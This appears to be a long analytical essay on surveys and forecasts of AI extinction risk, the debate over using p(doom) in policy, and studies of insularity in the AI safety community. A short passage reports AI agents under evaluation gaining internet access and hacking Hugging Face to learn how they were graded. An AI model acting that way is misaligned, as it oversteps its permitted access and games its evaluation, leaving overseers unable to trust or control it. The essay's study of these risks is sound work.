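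### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the research group that catalogued Etzioni's 2016 poll, has tried to measure that share. Katja Grace has led its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In each one, the team wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, and most of the questions stayed the same from year to year. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives these results for the first three:

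| Survey | Replies | Publication venues | Response rate | Median probabilities of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | about 17% | 5%, 5%, 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 15% | 5%, 5%, 10%, 5% |

(The last column has several figures because the team asked about such outcomes in several ways.)

In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone whose contact details it could find from the six venues. All respondents got a question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans, and one possible answer was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random:

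- The general question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The loss-of-control question asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome.
- The 100-year question was the general one with a time limit of 100 years.

The 1,321 people who answered the general question gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

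Campaigners often cite the lower of these shares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it, along with the Center's statement and Bengio's 20%, as evidence of "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. If 38% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, 62% put it lower. Even a 5% chance of losing everything is a significant threat by any ordinary standard, so the survey supports the word "significant", but not a consensus on anything like 20%.

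### Did worried researchers reply more often?

About 17,000 of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If all of them would have given a probability below 10%, only about 5% to 7% of all the researchers contacted would have given 10% or more. The response rate alone cannot rule this out, so the case for the survey depends on who did not reply.

A self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard who answered a slightly reworded version of the general question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and their median was between 40% and 60%. The rewording and over two years of AI progress since the 2023 survey may explain some of the difference, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are also likely to be worried about it already.

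Grace's team took several steps to avoid recruiting such a group. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team offered many respondents $50 and sent repeated reminders. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

Critics also suspected that unworried people had quit the survey partway through, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace calculated that even if everyone whose answers were missing had been among the least worried, the medians for both types of extinction question would still be 5%.

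The bias would also have to be large. If only 20% of the researchers contacted put the risk at 5% or more, but they made up half of the replies, then with an overall response rate of 14%, about 35% of them must have replied, compared with about 9% of the others. A difference that large is hard to explain when the invitation hardly hinted at the subject.

The team checked some differences between groups directly, and the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups replied at similar rates. Women replied about two thirds as often as average and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have made the result look less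 alarming.

AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, and Grace accepts that members of that community were probably keener to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median was still 5%.

This is the best evidence that campaigners did not produce the result by filling in the survey, but it also weakens the argument from expertise. If researchers who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, their 5% does not seem to come from technical knowledge or careful study. Some may have wanted a small number that did not sound complacent. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so study didn't make them less worried.

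### The same question in different words

The question about losing control of AI was the only one with a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that more worried people happened to get the loss-of-control question. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

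Answers about dates varied much more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations could be fully automated only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years after the first. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

Grace replies that her team asks similar questions in several ways to find effects of wording, and reports the effects it finds. She regards the finding on extinction as robust because all the median answers were 5% or 10%. That is fair if the claim is that researchers don't treat the risk as negligible. But the higher figure is twice the lower, and someone using the survey to decide how much to spend on prevention would want to know which to believe.

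All the questions also asked for percentages, which may have raised the answers. The American college graduates whom titotal wrote about gave far lower figures in the "1 in X" format. Grace doubts that this explains the AI researchers' figures. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would presumably enter 0% or 1%, but many respondents gave 10% or more. She also points out that nobody seems to have replicated the graduates' result.

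Her reply counters the idea that people merely rounded up, but it is less effective against titotal's example of an imaginary friend, Ed, who answered 5% to a question about a volcano because 1% felt arrogant. AI Impacts could test for this by giving a random half of its next respondents the "1 in X" version of the question.

Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction. Respondents could have been thinking of a future in which people survive without power, and some mentioned such outcomes in written comments. Journalists tended to drop this distinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* said that AI might "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The article combined the cause from the loss-of-control question with the 5% median from the general question, and left out disempowerment.

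### Expertise in building and in forecasting

Even a perfect sample would not answer the old objection that building AI and predicting its effects are different skills. Grace and her colleagues largely agree, and told readers not to treat experts' predictions as "a reliable guide to objective truth". Grace writes that respondents disagreed so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate.

She gives two reasons for asking them anyway. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People had often claimed that none were, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if true. Second, governments have to guess, because a decision to speed up AI or to regulate it depends on some view of the dangers. A rough guess from thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

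The first reason seems right, and it doesn't depend on skill in forecasting. The second depends on whether better guesses are available. The obvious alternative is the superforecasters' much lower figures, though the superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did. Pinker would presumably also want to hear from historians and psychologists, whom AI Impacts did not survey.

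A survey that asks only about extinction cannot show how it ranks among researchers' other worries. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. These figures are above the 12.5% that each risk would have got if the experts had chosen at random, but no risk was chosen by a majority. The survey question covered only five years, though, and a researcher could be more worried about cyberattacks before 2030 and about extinction after it.

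### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which gives a fair idea of the respondents' mood. AI Impacts describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey had nearly 1,200 more respondents.

According to Alexander, over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. He stresses that most respondents were academics without ties to a company, which makes the survey a better reply to the charge of regulatory capture than any list of signatories.

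The words he quotes appeared in all three direct questions in the 2023 survey, so how far opinion had moved since then depends on which question he means. The median answer to the general question in 2023 was 5%, so fewer than half of respondents gave 10% or more. If over half did so in 2024, researchers had become clearly more worried. On the loss-of-control question, at least half had already given 10% or more in 2023, so the new figure might reflect little or no change.

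*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This does not update the extinction figures, since people can favour a slowdown for other reasons, such as unemployment or cyberattacks. Alexander thinks those figures would probably be higher today, and AI has since advanced faster than most researchers expected.

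## 2024: the argument that extinction probabilities have no basis

By 2024, government officials were discussing extinction probabilities. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. That July, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that officials should not base decisions on any of these numbers. Arvind Narayanan is a computer science professor at Princeton and Sayash Kapoor was his doctoral student, so their criticism could not be dismissed as uninformed about AI.

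Narayanan and Kapoor's claim concerns public policy. They had no objection to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and thought companies might find the forecasts helpful. But governments, they argued, have to justify their use of power. We are free to ignore a pundit's odds for the Kentucky Derby. If officials restrict the open release of AI models because of a forecast, however, they owe the people who lose by it an explanation, and only the forecaster can supply one. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence.

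### Induction, deduction and judgment

They considered three ways in which a forecaster might convince a sceptic. The first is induction, which estimates a probability from a reference class of similar past events. A car insurer uses the accidents of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers it counts as similar. A reference class is harder to choose for political events. No country had ever left the euro, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the term "superforecaster", pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

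People have tried several reference classes for extinction from AI, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about. They accepted that this is a matter of degree, since no reference class is exactly correct. But the choice of class matters far more for AI extinction than for car insurance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics started from slow change and the worried participants started from extinct mammals, and their estimates ended up more than a hundredfold apart.

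The second way is deduction from a reliable theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. He can be so precise because he has deduced that the man is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which one.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the methods work for only one existential risk, asteroid impacts, where induction and deduction can be combined. Nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the trend to large impacts. They can then use nuclear test data and some physics to work out how big an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin the world's agriculture. titotal's estimate of extinction by terrorism also extended a trend,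 but no physics supported the assumption that the trend would continue.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI lack the observations and physics that support estimates of asteroid risk. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor found these assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and they bear only on when such AI might arrive.

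The remaining option is subjective probability, which in their view doesn't remove the need for evidence and only excuses the forecaster from showing it. They read the reasons given by participants in the 2022 tournament and found hardly any quantitative models of what would follow the arrival of powerful AI. Participants speculated much as other people do. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

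This part of the essay is hard to answer. It also applies to Carlsmith's six steps, because each of his six percentages is itself a judgment.

### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

Weather forecasters don't have to explain themselves to each listener, because people can check how often they are right. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a track record can't do the same for extinction forecasts. First, skill may not carry over from one subject to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record would not persuade us. Second, long-range forecasts take too long to grade. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by grading forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, but Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that future participants could simply copy the tournament's published medians.

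Third, they argued that scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. Under the logarithmic score, forecasters receive the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance loses 0.01 points, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance loses almost nothing. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the penalty for the 1% forecast is only 0.0001.

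To show how much this matters, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but they concluded that each would have to answer about 100 million (10⁸) questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion (10¹²) under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of scoring better.

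The numbers are so large because F's advantage is tiny compared with luck. G goes wrong on only one question in a hundred. On those questions F's expected lead under the logarithmic score is of the order of 0.01, so over all questions it is of the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Meanwhile a forecaster who happens to get questions that are nearly certain will do better than one who gets toss-ups. The essay puts the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so over N questions luck shifts the average by about √(0.1/N). With 100 million questions that is 0.00003, comfortably less than F's lead. Under the Brier score F's lead is only about 0.01³, or one in a million, and it takes about a trillion questions to bring luck below that. (These are orders of magnitude. Including the constant factors raises the logarithmic figure to about 2 billion.)

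Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a systematic tendency to overestimate rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". But most of the difficulty in detecting it comes from giving forecasters F and G different questions. Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then give the same answer and get the same score on 99 questions in 100, so luck on those questions cancels out when their scores are compared.

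The essay does not include the following calculation, which keeps its other assumptions but lets F and G answer the same questions. Take only events whose true probability, p, is below 1%. When such an event doesn't happen, F gains about 0.01 − p on G. When it does happen, F loses ln(0.01/p). Averaged over all values of p below 1%, F's expected lead is about 0.0025 per question, and the variance of that lead is also about 0.0025. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the total expected lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations:

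N × 0.0025 = 1.645 × √(N × 0.0025)

N = 1.645² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,080

If the true probabilities range from 0 to 100%, only one question in a hundred distinguishes the two forecasters, so telling them apart takes about 100 times as many questions. The same method works for the Brier score.

| Questions that F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (the essay's setup) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
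| The same questions, with probabilities from 0 to 100% | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same questions, all with probabilities below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

(The 1.645 assumes a bell curve, which is a rough fit when only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. The exact figure is a few hundred higher.)

We can detect gross exaggeration even sooner by simply counting how many of the forecast events happen. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one in a million chance. If 1% were right, about three should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. When none happens, we have good reason to think that 1% was too high.

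So exaggeration of rare risks is detectable in principle, but much of the argument survives. Detecting it would take a thousand resolved questions about events with a chance below 1%, and the whole 2022 tournament had only 172 questions. The number needed also grows as the probabilities shrink. If G's floor were one in 10,000, it would take about 100,000 questions about events rarer than that. This is as much of a problem for someone who says that the chance of doom is one in a million as for someone who says 10%. And a good record on a thousand rare floods, plane crashes and coups would not show that a forecaster knows anything about superintelligence. The reference class problem is therefore the main objection to relying on track records, and the objection about scoring adds less than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

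They also argued that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they thought an unsure forecaster would sensibly report the high end of their range. This is not quite right, because the score rewards reporting the average. A forecaster who thinks it 90% likely that a risk is one in 10,000, and 10% likely that it is one in ten, should report about 1%. That is a hundred times the figure the forecaster thinks most likely, and they suggest in a footnote to the essay that the median might better express what the forecaster believes. But the average is the right number for a bet, and an official deciding how much to spend on prevention is in effect making a bet. The official should still ask how the forecaster arrived at 1%, since someone who thinks the risk is probably negligible can report that figure.

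### The case for using numbers anyway

Earlier in 2024, Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He observed that everyone accepts statements such as "humanity probably won't land on Mars before 2050". People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. He argued that percentages distinguish such cases better than a growing list of adverbs.

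Narayanan and Kapoor recommended Alexander's post and largely agreed with it. They accepted that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and argued only that the estimates for AI extinction were too unreliable for policy. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) therefore missed their point when it attributed the essay to a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in.

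Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, Nuño Sempere's forecasting group. Suppose the group gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. Events it rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on its numbers would do better than one who guessed, so Alexander sees no reason not to call the 17% the chance of impeachment. He then puts the probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%, and says we should treat that number in exactly the same way. But the 17% is trustworthy because the group has answered many similar questions and people have checked the results. Nobody has such a record on human extinction. Alexander himself says that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment.

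He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for one we suspect is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to him on this point than the essays' titles suggest. They want officials to ask this, and they think forecasts should come with a clear account of the method and evidence.

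More doubtfully, Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. The podcast episode *contra scott alexander on probability* called this kind of default "insane". The default is flawed because it depends on how we list the possibilities. It is 50% if AI either destroys us or doesn't, but a third if AI destroys us, enslaves us or does neither. Alexander's main point still holds, because he used the example to argue that we know quite a lot, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

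The most direct reply to the essay was *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), published in August. Molly Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that vague words only hide what the claims are. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant to them, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor use such words too, and Hickman wanted to know what they meant by a "negligible" risk.

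Hickman illustrated the use of numbers with two people who disagree about AI. One puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the other at 10%. Both would worry more if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. We learn more about how they see the world from these reactions than from their starting figures.

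However, the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand chance of extinction if one happens imply at least a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the person's original estimate of one in a million. Hickman seems not to have noticed. In a way the error supports her, because nobody could have caught it if the person had only called extinction "extremely unlikely". It also shows how easily people who work with forecasts can write down very small probabilities without checking that they are consistent.

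She cited nuclear war as another important risk without a clear reference class. James Acton, who wrote about it for Metaculus, compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 US election using only the elections held before 1804. He thought people should try anyway, partly because forecasting makes them ask what would raise or lower the odds.

Hickman's real example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators confidently contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example reflects well on forecasting, but it is a single success that she picked afterwards. The forecasters also had new reports every few days and learned within three months whether they were right.

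Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized the tournament because a repeat might produce different numbers. Hickman thought this was a strength, because estimates should change in response to news. She is right if news causes the change, but her argument doesn't apply if the wording of the question causes it, as it did with the American college graduates.

Hickman also thought that forecasters who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust. Narayanan and Kapoor were open to forecasts of AI progress, which people can check, if the question is meaningful. Over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because Metaculus defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they considered weak evidence of whether AI would replace workers.

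They also wrote that anyone who relies on extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. That advice looks worse now that some of the superforecasters' predictions about AI progress have proved wrong. But the tournament's early results support the two authors' broader doubt about judging extinction forecasts by forecasters' records on short-term questions.

Hickman thought the exact spread of estimates mattered less than identifying the warning signs of a catastrophe, and she did not defend p(doom) as a guide to policy in itself. In a comment under her post, she wrote that single numbers are a poor way to express how someone thinks the world works. Her position differs little from Narayanan and Kapoor's, except that she thinks the numbers help people find those warning signs.

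### Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor worried most about how officials might use extinction probabilities. A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all the lives that might follow, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. Bostrom's calculation with trillions of digital minds works this way. Narayanan and Kapoor compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs whatever we give up by believing.

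The comparison to Pascal's wager is fair to arguments that depend on tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky or most others who warn of doom, because they think the probability is high. People don't call home insurance a Pascal's wager, although most houses never burn down. A 10% chance that everyone alive will die would justify a great deal of prevention, even without counting future generations.

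Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would call for drastic measures, perhaps including a halt to AI development. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. They object that nobody can tell an official which figure to use. The case against drastic measures therefore rests on the weakness of the evidence, and the comparison to Pascal adds little to it.

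### Who has to prove what

The essay looks only at reasons why estimates might be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in a footnote that people were using high estimates to argue for restrictions on freedom, and therefore had to defend their numbers. This reasoning rests on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

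After arguing that nobody can estimate the risk, the essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In the comments, a reader named Hickman objected that the uncertainty applies to this claim too, and asked how much restrictions would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue the point in a later essay, but in this one they rejected other people's estimates and then relied on their own judgment about the same risk.

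A burden of proof determines who must produce evidence before the state acts. It doesn't make the danger smaller, just as an acquittal for lack of evidence doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Societies place the burden differently in different fields. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but a publisher doesn't have to show that a book is harmless. Whether the most powerful AI systems should be treated more like medicines or more like books is a political question, and people who agree about the evidence can still answer it differently.

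Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high. They should, and a government that accepts it doesn't know how high the risk is would apply both tests.

Another commenter objected that AI risk has no baseline that leaves out safety work. We can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and the danger from climate change as if nobody would cut emissions for the climate's sake. We can't do the same for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. A low p(doom) may therefore mean that AI is fairly safe, or that the forecaster expects people to work hard on making it safe. In the second case, the low number is not a reason to skip that work. The commenter thought this made probabilities useless for AI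 risk. A better remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one with a proposed policy and one without it, although each would be as hard to justify as a single one.

### Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 and 2026

They restated the argument in April 2025 in a much longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay called catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative risk", meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research might settle whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements resolved the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different because it mostly reflects events that have not yet been decided.

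By this definition a speculative risk can still deserve attention, and astronomers were right to keep watching YR4. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wanted more research on AI risks, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against attack. They called this approach resilience, and much of it makes sense whatever one's p(doom). They opposed policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, partly because a world that relied on those policies would be vulnerable if they failed.

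They also stated their own starting assumption, that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for familiar patterns to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is a reasonable default, but it is also a choice of reference class, and they can't prove it is the right one any more than a worried forecaster can prove that extinct mammals are the right one. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, disputed six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI is enough without aligning it. The two camps nevertheless published a joint piece, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, in Asterisk magazine in November 2025.

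In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they had renamed after their essay, that a measure needs stronger justification the more it shows of three warning signs: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it falls on people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses the normal process of government. They did not rule out precaution.

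Events that summer changed some of their views. OpenAI was evaluating hundreds of AI agents when the agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. The 2025 essay had argued that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions, but these agents did their damage during testing. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published that September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking.

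Kapoor and Narayanan still thought much of their view had held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, as one would expect if danger grows gradually. Kapoor and Narayanan now wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do, and called for urgent action on AI-enabled hacking even though they couldn't yet be certain that attackers would gain the advantage. They based this position on new evidence of a specific danger rather than on a probability of extinction, though they still had to judge the danger likely enough to act on.

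## 2021 to 2025: studies of how the AI safety community forms its beliefs

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction probabilities have no sound basis, but that doesn't explain why so many thoughtful people hold high ones. Critics of the AI safety community think its members read the same essays, take money from the same funders and mistake one another's agreement for evidence. Between 2021 and 2025, several researchers and journalists studied how the community works and found many close ties, but nobody measured how much those ties change what people believe.

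### Cremer and Kemp

Two of the earliest critics worked inside the field. When they released their paper *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticised the study of existential risk in general, of which AI is only a part. They argued that a single outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach, had shaped the whole field. It combines the hope that technology will transform humanity, the ethical theory that a world with more happy lives is better, and the belief that the far future matters most.

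Few people hold all three views, and Cremer and Kemp thought it wrong for such an unrepresentative group to define which risks matter to everyone. They wanted researchers to treat how likely extinction is and how bad it would be as separate questions. They also asked the field to borrow methods from established risk assessment, recruit more varied people and open its policy proposals to democratic debate.

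An unusual ethical outlook may affect who joins the field and which arguments they spend years developing, but it doesn't by itself make anyone's probability estimates too high. For example, someone who thinks extinction would prevent trillions of future lives has a reason to care about a 1% risk, but not to estimate that risk at 10%.

The paper's reception is more direct evidence of insularity. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over it. Several senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures might lose their funding. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified, but thought that a field isn't free if people in it have this fear. They thanked the many effective altruists who had read drafts and argued with them fairly, though others had accused them of poor scholarship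 and bad intentions.

This account comes from two people describing their own paper, and it doesn't show that any funder punished a critic. But fear of losing a grant would be hard to see from outside, because it would mainly stop people from writing critical papers. It could be one cause of the shortage of sceptical arguments that Sempere later noticed.

### Ahmed's four channels

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published the most detailed outside study, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the journal First Monday in 2024. Ahmed had known people in the community since graduate school at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the group had seemed to her tightly clustered but outside the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to its causes through the FTX Future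 Fund, and Ahmed wanted to see what such a close-knit community would do with the money.

The team started from the people and projects the fund supported, and from the careers site of 80,000 Hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the method as ethnography, with the researchers observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. (Interviews with people who work on alignment belonged to a separate project, according to Princeton CITP, the university centre where the team worked.) The paper calls its subject an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and describes four channels through which this one sustains itself:

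- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advisers draw people in. 80,000 Hours ranked causes by importance, tractability and neglect, put AI risk near the top, and listed jobs at AI companies and elsewhere that might reduce it.
- **Forecasting.** Members put dates and probabilities on future AI and debate them with one another.
- **Research papers.** Much of the work appears on the community's own forums without peer review. In an interview on Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed described people "riffing off of each other" at great speed because the problem felt so urgent.
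- **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for essays or technical work on questions that they choose.

The channels reinforce one another. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company, and spends evenings reading safety research on the forums where these ideas began. Each step is reasonable, but the student never has to engage with anyone who thinks the whole idea is mistaken.

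Ahmed found the people in the community earnest, though not all of them shared its beliefs. Some who wore effective altruist merchandise said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Some computer science professors had used FTX money to buy time away from teaching, apparently without asking what their funder believed. A colleague at Princeton asked whether the community had a culture of disclosing such ties, as researchers with tobacco money must. Ahmed answered that it had the opposite. The team had seen forum users advise one another not to mention that a project was connected to effective altruism.

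In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and worried that readers would mistake their views for the field's consensus.

The study is good evidence that the channels exist and that the same people use several of them, but weaker evidence that the channels distort anyone's beliefs. The First Monday paper has no comparison group, and someone could draw a similar map of cancer research, with its student societies, conferences, journals and prizes. The team also did not record what people believed before they joined. *Epistemic Norms* concludes from the study that there is a risk of monoculture, which is fair because the study shows only a risk.

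The paper also has its own insularity problem. The editors of the special issue in which it appeared told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that had been hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. The editors called this "supportive" peer review and may have had good reasons for it, since earlier reviewers had pressed some contributors to be less critical of computer scientists. But people on LessWrong could defend their forums in much the same way.

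### Funders, employers and friends

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article by Celia Ford in the AI publication Transformer, names the organisations and people involved. Ford discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is one of the funders the article discusses. This connection gives Transformer a reason to go easy on the community, so its criticisms are somewhat more credible than a rival's would be, though readers can't tell what the article left out.

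According to Ford, Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. A small group of donors close to effective altruism also paid for much of the training of new researchers, including MATS, a programme that matches beginners with mentors.

Ford's best example is METR, whose measurements of AI progress many forecasters rely on. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. It also hired people from 80,000 Hours and from two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

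None of this shows that METR's measurements are wrong, and outsiders can check many of them. But a forecaster, the organisation whose data the forecaster uses and the foundation that funds both may not be three separate sources of opinion. Open Philanthropy also funded much of the evidence on extinction probabilities, including Carlsmith's report and the 2023 study that paired sceptics with worried people.

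Friendship and geography add to this. Much of the field lives in London or around San Francisco Bay, and some of its members work with, live with and date one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Ford that it is "so much easier" to take on someone you already know, because a stranger needs vetting. He is surely right, but if everyone hires this way, the field will end up full of people who already knew each other.

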